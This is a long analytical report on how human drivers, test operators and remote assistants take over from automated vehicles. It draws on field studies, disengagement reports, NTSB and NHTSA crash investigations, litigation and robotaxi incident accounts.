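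Everyone who experienced automated driving in these studies responded to the takeover requests. In *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) see a need for such work because most earlier evidence came from virtual settings. But success in routine takeovers is weak evidence of how the rare driver who has fallen asleep would respond, and a researcher in the back seat probably discourages sleep.

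There is little data on private owners of Level 3 cars because few people have bought them. Expert drivers who described their thoughts aloud while using automation in real traffic jams mostly kept watching the road, even though the system was meant to let them stop. They wanted to know the reasons for takeover requests, and some wanted to take over early to keep traffic flowing. At least on short trips, such drivers behave more like Level 2 supervisors than passengers. They may become less careful if they own the car and use the system daily for a year.

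### Why Level 2 drivers take over

Level 2 cars are common enough for researchers to study at scale, but a simple count of takeovers is hard to interpret because many have nothing to do with danger. MIT researchers who recorded Tesla owners' driving reported in 2019 that the owners took over in a difficult situation about once every nine miles (15 km) of automated driving.

In the survey reported in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, 76% of respondents reported switching off partial automation when they did not trust it, and 68% when driving was fun. Fewer reported doing so when they were bored (26%) or noticed they were getting sleepy (22%).

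These answers are mixed for safety. Drivers seem willing to step in when they doubt the car, but much less willing when their own alertness is in doubt. Sleepiness may even lead them to leave the system on, since a tired driver could reasonably think that a car that holds its lane is safer than one that doesn't. At Level 2, that reasoning fails if the driver then has to take over. The figures are also self-reported, and people may not remember or admit what they do when drowsy.

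Some disengagements, in which automated driving ends, are unintended. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described switching off Tesla's Autopilot by mistake while turning the wheel slightly to prove that their hands were on it. Others said the system ended the automation because they had ignored its reminders, in one case during a phone call or while listening to music. A log that recorded only the number of disengagements would not distinguish these cases from one in which a driver steered away from a lorry.

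The accidental cases show why the force needed for an override matters. If drivers must turn the wheel slightly to show they are paying attention, and a slightly larger turn ends the steering assistance, some will end it by mistake. A camera that checks the driver's gaze avoids that problem, but it does not solve the one that Victor and colleagues found.

### Attention after weeks of use

Drivers' habits change as they get used to a system, and a one-hour experiment is too short to show this. Researchers from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a four-week field trial in 2021. Twenty volunteers drove either a Volvo with lane centring and adaptive cruise control or a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control alone. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement,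 such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

The track results are consistent with drivers losing more attention when the system also steers, since drivers who did their own steering handled the obstacle without a crash. However, the trial was small, and the two groups drove different cars.

IIHS also reported in 2024 on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with the system on and triggered more than 3,800 attention warnings. Over time they learned to respond before the warnings escalated, then often went back to what they had been doing. Warnings can evidently teach drivers to respond to the system without getting them to watch the road. Regulation 171 partly addresses this with its provision on repeated glances.

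The MIT recordings of Tesla owners were more encouraging, because those drivers seemed to stay alert to difficult situations. But the owners were early buyers of a new technology and may have been unusually interested in how it performed.

None of these studies included enough driving to link attention to crashes. Even at a high estimate of five police-reported crashes per million miles, 12,000 miles would produce an average of 0.06 crashes. Researchers would need hundreds of trials of that size to detect even a moderate difference in crash rates, so they count glances and warnings instead.

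### Have Level 2 systems reduced crashes?

Insurance claims and police records cover far more driving. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined such records and said in 2024 that they had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Some cars with the technology crashed less, but in one Nissan model the reductions were not concentrated on the fast roads where drivers would use it most. Other equipment on the same cars, or differences between the people who bought them, could explain the lower rate.

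IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, and it works whether or not the car is steering itself. A Level 2 car may therefore be safer than an older car because of this braking, even if its Level 2 feature contributes nothing.

The lack of a proven benefit doesn't prove that Level 2 is harmful, since it might prevent some crashes through smoother driving and cause about as many through inattention. To separate these effects, researchers would need data, mostly held by manufacturers, on whether the system was on before each crash and how many miles drivers covered with it on, by type of road.

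### What California's disengagement reports count

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a paid test driver on board killed a pedestrian. Paid test drivers ought to be the best case for human takeover, because companies train them and tell them to watch the road, and noticing errors is their job. California requires them to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take over immediately.

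For years California's Department of Motor Vehicles required every company with a testing permit to file an annual report on disengagements. A disengagement counted only if the technology detected its own failure or if safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Switching the system off for a lunch break, for example, did not count. Companies also reported the miles driven and, for each disengagement, the cause, who started it and the type of road.

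News articles often divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies. The department warned against such comparisons, which can mislead because driving conditions differ. If one company reports one disengagement in 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and another reports ten over the same distance in central San Francisco, the second company's software could easily be better.

The companies also had to judge which events to report. A test driver who brakes because a cyclist is wobbling may have prevented a collision or simply been cautious, so the company has to decide what it thinks the car would have done. Ranking companies by their number of disengagements also gives them a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would lower the number but make the tests more dangerous.

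The reports also left out a lot of relevant driving. They excluded driver assistance, however advanced, because California does not treat a Level 2 car as autonomous. They also excluded commercial driverless trips under a deployment permit, which did not count as testing. As a company moved its best-performing cars into service, its reports increasingly covered newer software or unfamiliar places.

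In April 2025 the department proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with more specific reporting, including of system failures that affect driving and of vehicles that get stuck in the road. This would be more useful, since a car that blocks a junction is a problem whether or not a human was there to disengage the automated system. The new figures would not be comparable with the old ones, so lower numbers would not show that the cars had improved.

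### Simulating the collision that did not happen

How much a disengagement matters depends mainly on what would have happened without it. In 2020 Waymo published an analysis that tried to determine this for its cars around Phoenix. It covered 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) of automated driving, almost all with a trained driver behind the wheel.

The method starts from the recorded positions and speeds of everything around the car when the driver took over. Waymo's software then continues driving in a simulation, while models predict how the other road users would have reacted. If the simulated car touches anything, the disengagement counts as a prevented collision, and the simulation estimates how severe the impact would have been.

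Waymo counted 47 collisions or other contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. If the simulations were right, test drivers prevented about 62% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. This is the clearest case for takeover by trained drivers, and California's reports could not measure how many contacts drivers prevented.

The 29 simulated outcomes are predictions. A nearby driver might have braked harder than the model assumed, or not at all, and nobody can rerun the real event to check. Waymo also chose the models and ran the simulations on its own software. The 62% comes from professional drivers who were watching the road throughout, so it doesn't apply to the owner of a Level 3 car who is answering email.

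Now that its driverless service has grown, Waymo no longer needs to simulate what its cars would do without a driver, because it can study their actual driverless crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study of 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' vehicles with the automation engaged. The researchers estimated that 22% were serious enough that a driver would have to report them to the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these reportable crashes, 64 of them while driverless. That is 1.3 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate IIHS puts 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

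The other 25 Waymo crashes happened under supervision. Determining whether test drivers made the cars even safer would require the supervised mileage and a way to adjust for where and why the company was testing. Cars with a test driver may be running new software in a new city, so a higher crash rate would not show that the drivers made them less safe.

Waymo says that 43% of the collisions it reported under the federal reporting order changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph (1.6 km/h). It adds that nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have such light collisions, presumably because people rarely report them. Comparisons with human drivers are therefore more reliable for serious crashes, but these are less frequent and so take more miles to measure.

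### Injuries to test drivers

Test drivers who supervise automated cars can also be injured. Around the start of September 2026, the news site TechCrunch published an investigation based on records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, the injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and many followed hard braking or a quick change of direction. Some of the injuries at Waymo happened at its depots. The vehicles included Toyota Highlanders the companies had fitted with sensors for testing.

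*Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries at Waymo and Zoox over 2024 and 2025, and mentions one driver who was off work for 175 days. Waymo reported 11 of the injuries for 2025, most of them from hard braking, according to *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026).

Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* adds that the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the software sometimes shut down, which also made the cars stop suddenly.

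A test driver can do little about this kind of error. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² slows by 29 km/h in one second, so she feels the jolt before she can decide whether the braking is justified. To override it she would have to press the accelerator, which would be reckless unless she was sure the road ahead was clear. Human takeover works better when a system fails to act than when it acts suddenly for no reason.

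An injury rate cannot be calculated from these records because they omit the hours and miles that the test drivers worked. The data are also incomplete because OSHA's reporting requirements are narrow, as Engadget notes. According to Gizmodo, TechCrunch found that injuries rose significantly as companies, particularly Waymo, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. The extra driving alone could explain the increase, or the software could be braking harder in unfamiliar places.

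## Investigations of crashes in which the driver did not take over

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test driver did not step in when the car failed to act, although that was the driver's main job. It also investigated several crashes in which owners of Level 2 cars did not take over. The NTSB uses the cars' recordings to reconstruct the last seconds before a crash and determines a probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

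### Tempe, 2018

Uber was testing an ADS in a modified Volvo, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. At 9.58 pm on 18 March the car was driving itself at 72 km/h along a lit street when a woman began pushing her bicycle across, away from any crosswalk. The times before impact below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except the second, which Smart Cities Dive reports:

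- 5.6 seconds: The system detected the woman. It tracked her until the crash without ever classifying her correctly or predicting her path.
- 1.2 seconds: The system recognised that a collision was imminent.
- About 1 second: The operator looked back at the road. She had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.
- 0.02 seconds: The operator began to steer left. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her.

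The software first classified the woman as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times, according to Fortune (2019). It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it detected the danger, the car could not avoid her without exceeding its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator was therefore the last safeguard, but the car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

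The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. A rough calculation supports this. The car covered about 112 m in the 5.6 seconds between the sensors first detecting her and the impact, and braking at 6 m/s² from 72 km/h takes 34 m. If the operator could also see her that early, the operator could have waited almost four seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

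The Board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Fortune reported that Uber told the Board its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but Uber had already studied this crash, and the software might not do as well when a pedestrian behaves in a different unusual way.

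### Mountain View, 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the crash cushion in front of a concrete divider. The driver died. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

According to the Board's 2020 report, Autopilot had been on for about 19 minutes. Around six seconds before impact, the car steered left into the paved triangle where a ramp splits from the main road. Once it was no longer following another car, it sped up from about 100 to 114 km/h, toward the speed the driver had set. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Its last reminder to hold the wheel had come more than 15 minutes earlier, and it detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. Phone records showed that a game was running on the driver's phone.

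In this crash the automation created the danger by steering the car out of its lane. The driver had about six seconds to notice, with no stopped car ahead to alert him sooner. The Board identified the probable cause as Autopilot's limitations combined with the driver's distraction and overreliance, and named Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor.

Autopilot at that time inferred attention from small forces on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking up. The checks were also very infrequent. In the first fatal Autopilot crash, in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

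### San Antonio, 2024

The Board's 2026 report covers two crashes, eight days apart, of Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways. BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, a method that was supposed to overcome the weakness of steering-wheel checks.

At 9.48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Honda was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver was very drunk, and the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped. The Ford approached at 120 km/h on a straight, lit road with little traffic. The police saw no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. He had bought the car new, and it had covered about 19,000 km.

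The Ford's driver could have seen the Honda from 396 m away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. Braking at 6 m/s² from the Ford's speed takes 93 m, so he could have spent nine seconds working out that the Honda wasn't moving and still have stopped. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of him changed lanes in time. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before the Ford hit the Honda and killed the man inside.

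The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. The car warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

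It did so because BlueCruise issued its first alert only after the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. (Regulation 171 accepts the same minimum glance but also requires a way to deal with repeated ones.) With these settings, a driver could in principle look away about 96% of the time without triggering an alert.

The NTSB compares this with the criteria of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn a driver who looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver would have reached ten seconds at about the time he received his second alert, so the rule would have added little at that point. It might still have helped in the last five seconds,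 when none of his glances at the road was long enough to reset the count.

The driver later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. He may well have believed it, since he kept looking up and the car had stopped warning him. The Board concluded that distraction, probably by the navigation system, and overreliance on the automation caused the crash, and that the car's failure to detect the Honda contributed to it.

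### Philadelphia, 2024

At 3.16 am on 3 March, the Ford was travelling at about 115 km/h on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, through a work zone with a limit of 72 km/h. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and a man in a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both men, one of whom was standing beside the cars and the other getting out.

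This car recorded more than the one in San Antonio, including what its sensors detected in the last two seconds.

| Time before impact | The car | The driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 s | Warned her to look at the road | Had looked away for at least 5 s |
| 5 s | Recorded her gaze as directed at the windscreen from here to the impact | Could have seen the stopped cars from about here if nothing blocked her view |
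| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Tracked a moving vehicle, probably one swerving around the stopped cars | Was holding what looks like a phone, in a photograph taken by the monitoring camera |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | Detected no vehicle ahead | Did not brake or steer |
| 0.4 s | Detected a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 | Did not brake or steer |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Requested a collision warning, which may never have sounded | Did not brake or steer |

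The photograph made the investigators doubt the gaze data. They put a volunteer in an identical car and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel and look at it. The monitoring system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it could not detect an object between his eyes and the road.

The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A test also found cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case had no trial date yet.

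The curve and crest of the road limited her view to about 160 m. At 114 km/h, braking at 6 m/s², she would have had to start braking within 2.4 seconds of seeing the Elantra come into view to stop in time. At the speed limit, she would have had 6.3 seconds.

Both figures assume a clear view, but a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the stopped cars until late. The Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the barriers, so even a driver who reacts may be harmed. The Board still concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least start to avoid the stopped cars.

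The Board attributed the crash to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to the driver's distraction from overrelying on the system and misusing it. Her speed and Ford's design also contributed. Ford sells a cruise control that reads speed limits, but BlueCruise does not require drivers to use it. Even when it is on, drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 32 km/h.

### Why neither Ford braked for a stopped car

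Both Fords had automatic emergency braking switched on, but it did not activate in either crash. Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control is also designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. It also said it would not expect current emergency braking to recognise a stationary car reliably at night at motorway speed.

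That engineering choice is defensible, because unnecessary braking has injured robotaxi test drivers. But it leaves the driver as the main protection against hitting a stopped car on a motorway, and Ford's owner's manual does not specifically mention the 105 km/h restriction. A driver whose car has stopped smoothly behind queues in town has no reason to expect it to respond differently to a stationary car at higher speed.

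From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle by braking automatically at speeds up to 100 km/h. Between 100 and 145 km/h, cars must still brake automatically, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow before impact. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 119 km/h started braking at the distance needed to stop from 100 km/h, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 63 km/h. Based on crash data the NTSB cites, this would cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%, regardless of where the driver was looking.

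### The federal review of Autopilot

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had examined 16 such crashes. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact, too late for the driver to take over.

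NHTSA had more detailed data for 11 of these crashes. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel leading up to the impact, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. This is consistent with the track experiments on silent failures, where holding the wheel did not help.

The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 after examining 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half of them because they lacked data, because another driver was at fault or because Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

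- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering assistance.

The accidental overrides are easy to overlook next to the frontal crashes, but they are what a minimum override force should prevent.

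NHTSA could judge how long the hazard was visible in 109 crashes. It was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of them (54%), including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Five seconds is within the range that simulator experiments have given participants to take over, but those participants were responding to an alarm, while many of these Tesla drivers had to realise for themselves that the car would not stop.

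In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. A software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switch on the steering assistance, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings. NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry into this remedy in April 2024 and soon identified 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. The inquiry was still open in late 2025.

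Even a good remedy would not prevent every crash, so twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed. Requiring drivers to opt in to the stricter setting is a more serious weakness, because those who most need it are probably the least likely to choose it.

### Supervised Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights, but it is still Level 2. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The inquiry concerns whether the system can detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras and respond appropriately. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall.

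In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into traffic violations, covering about 2.9 million cars. It started with 58 reports of cars that had, for example, driven through red lights or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. The agency is also examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to step in.

The driver has to respond differently to these failures than to a stopped car on a motorway. A car waiting at a red light gives no sign that it is about to set off, and once it moves, the driver may have only a second to brake before it enters the junction, so even an attentive driver could fail to stop it. If the inquiry finds that many drivers were watching and still could not react in time, better gaze monitoring will not solve the problem.

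### A foot on the accelerator

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 led to a lawsuit over how to interpret a driver's use of the accelerator to override a Level 2 system's speed control. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light, through a junction where the road ended, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

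Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It said no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the system too much and had expected it to warn him and brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for.

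Both accounts can be true of the same pedal press. McGee took control of the car's speed when he pressed the pedal, but he evidently did not think he had also taken over watching the road. A log can show that the pedal was down, but not what the driver thought he was now responsible for. UN rules for Level 3 cars address this by requiring the system to check the driver's attention at a takeover, but a Level 2 car has no such handover.

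On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned one-third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including roughly $43 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

### Misuse or a foreseeable design failure

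Carmakers mostly describe these crashes as misuse. Tesla did so in the Benavides case. Ford makes a milder argument, saying, according to Newsday, that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. On this view, the drivers had accepted a clear duty and broken it. The Mach-E owner's manual, for example, tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times. The criminal courts have largely taken the same approach. The operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

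The plaintiffs in the Benavides case argued that a carmaker should expect such lapses and design for them. NHTSA took a similar view when it closed its Autopilot investigation. It concluded that weak driver monitoring and a system that drivers could use almost anywhere had together led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

The NTSB names the driver first in its statements of probable cause, but it also points to decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. It cites an IIHS survey in which 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the maker, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving. A difference that large is hard to blame on drivers alone, since makers choose how their systems behave and how to market them.

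The design argument is strongest for the San Antonio crash. The driver was apparently sober, knew the system and was only about 8 km/h over the limit. He was using the car's own screen in a way that its monitoring allowed. The argument is weaker for the Philadelphia crash, because a drunk driver at that speed would have been dangerous in any car. But BlueCruise still maintained her speed and kept her in the lane while she apparently looked at her phone.

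The Board wants NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It also recommends federal guidelines for systems designed to keep drivers involved. One option is to lower the force needed to override the steering. A car with a lighter override holds its lane less precisely, and drivers who notice this tend to stay more engaged. Makers would have to accept a less polished product, and the approach works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel, so hands-free systems such as BlueCruise could not use it.

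### The takeovers that nobody investigates

Investigations of fatal crashes examine cases in which takeover failed. In each of its earlier Level 2 investigations, the NTSB found that the causes included inattention due to overreliance on the automation. These findings agree partly because the NTSB investigates crashes, and a driver who looks up in time to brake behind a stopped car doesn't crash. The recordings from these crashes are good evidence of how takeover can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

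Crash reports to NHTSA give an incomplete picture. Since 2021 the agency has required makers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla has many such cars on the road, but the NTSB suspects that the difference also reflects how makers learn of crashes. Tesla first learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars sent over the air. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum.

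A maker that collects less data therefore looks safer in the count. Even complete reports would cover only crashes, because the 2021 order does not require makers to report successful takeovers.

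## Incidents in driverless services and the people who step in

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, nobody inside can drive it away. Help has to come from remote company staff, an employee sent to the scene, or police and firefighters who may have been on their way to another call.

### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. His office published their replies in one file, which opens with Aurora's letter, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's letter describes how a request works:

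1. The car meets a situation it finds ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently continue.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question.
3. The agent reviews the situation and gives an answer, which can be anything from a check on whether the car is empty to a suggested path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
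5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for the next request, which may come from a different car.

Waymo says that its agents answer a car's request for help in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most requests itself before the agent replies. Agents don't watch particular cars in case something goes wrong. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 m in five seconds, so this kind of help cannot prevent a collision, and Waymo doesn't intend it to.

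A separate team of senior staff in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing.

### What the companies disclosed

The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the agent.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
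| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from a 2 mph (3 km/h) tool used only in training |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
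| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | No |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars that provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* says Chinese regulators long required roughly one agent for every three cars, and argues that Waymo's ratio shows its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

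The ratio rules out constant remote control. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 106 seconds per ride. But the ratio doesn't show that requests are rare. If a typical answer took ten seconds, the agents could handle up to ten requests per ride.

Markey's office is particularly worried about transmission delay. It cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, though it acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The worry seems somewhat misplaced for a car that drives itself while it waits for help. A quarter-second delay matters much less than the seconds an agent needs to understand the scene, or the minutes the car may wait if no agent is free.

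Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive the car remotely. They may take control only when the car is stationary and other options have failed. At the 16 km/h limit, a car moves 1.3 m during a 300 ms delay, which seems tolerable for clearing a junction but would not be for driving in traffic.

### Bad advice accepted, good advice refused

Every company told Markey that its system would ignore dangerous advice. His report gives a counterexample from an NTSB investigation, in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report doesn't establish where the assistant was working, so it can't show whether distance or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. (Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold local licences and receive training in US road rules.)

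The car's ability to reject an agent's advice probably protects against some errors better than others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. If the car's software cannot interpret something and sends a question to an agent, it has little to check the answer against, so a wrong answer is most likely to get through in the cases where human help was needed.

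Lou Pizzichillo, a pastor in Atlanta, filmed his first Waymo ride, in which the car stopped halfway through a three-point turn and left him sideways across a two-lane road. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*, an agent tried to guide the car out, then told him it was "not taking my suggestion" and that another specialist would help. The site could not independently verify his account.

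Pizzichillo's viewers asked why the agent couldn't override the car. Tesla's limited remote driving would suit this situation, since the car was stationary and needed to move only a few metres. But a company that allows remote driving also has to secure the connection against intruders and make sure the agent can see everything near the car. Aurora gives security as a reason for excluding remote driving entirely.

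### Passengers who want to stop or get out

A passenger who can ask the car to pull over may still be unable to reach a safe place. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 near San Francisco when it entered a construction zone, and police followed it. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) quotes him as saying that the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away".

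A manual brake of the kind AAMVA wants would be most useful in a case like this, because "Pull over" would have relied on the car to choose a safe place to stop just after it had misjudged a row of cones.

Other passengers have the opposite problem, because their car has stopped in a bad place. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that during heavy rain on 18 November 2026, one Waymo idled in the middle of a road and its rider was told to stay inside. That may have been sensible advice, given the passing traffic and the water on the street. Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes how holiday traffic disabled the cars, which can also leave passengers stuck.

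Leaving the car is sometimes the right choice. In San Diego that month, a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks as the crossing barriers came down. Station security staff said the two passengers got out when they saw the barriers falling, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier, breaking its rear window. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports no injuries. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* dates the event to 17 November.

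Waymo generally asks passengers to stay belted in after an unexpected stop. These passengers got out, and they were surely right to, because they could not have known that the car would free itself. A company's instructions therefore need to let passengers leave when they are in immediate danger, and the doors have to open when a passenger decides to do so. Leaving is riskier on a freeway, where the passenger would have to cross moving traffic on foot.

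### Passengers who need the car to keep moving

In September 2024, a man stepped in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked its passenger, Amina V., for her phone number. A second man joined him. The car would not drive while they blocked it, so she was stuck for a few minutes. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* relays her account from the Washington Post, which interviewed three women and one other passenger about threatening situations in Waymos.

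She called support, and an operator told her that staff had seen the incident through the cameras. Waymo said afterwards that riders in danger can use the ordinary commands or call 911 through the app. None of these options would move a man standing in front of the car. Pulling over would keep the passenger where the danger is, and changing the destination helps only if the car can turn or reverse.

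People can easily trap a car that reliably stops for pedestrians. A passenger override would be a poor remedy, since a frightened person could order the car to drive into someone. A human taxi driver would probably try something less drastic, such as reversing or turning into a side street, and might bend a traffic rule to get away. Waymo's agents can already propose paths, and the company's letter describes a car that backed up to make space during a remote-assistance session. If the road behind is clear, staff could presumably suggest reversing to help a threatened passenger.

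The San Diego car broke a lowered barrier to get off the tracks. Its software can apparently drive out of a dangerous place even when that means damaging property, although Waymo has not explained the decision. The software may not recognise two men demanding a phone number as a danger. Their behaviour could look much like that of two people hailing a taxi, so it is valuable to have a human watching the cameras.

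### Passengers who cannot respond

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute trip home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

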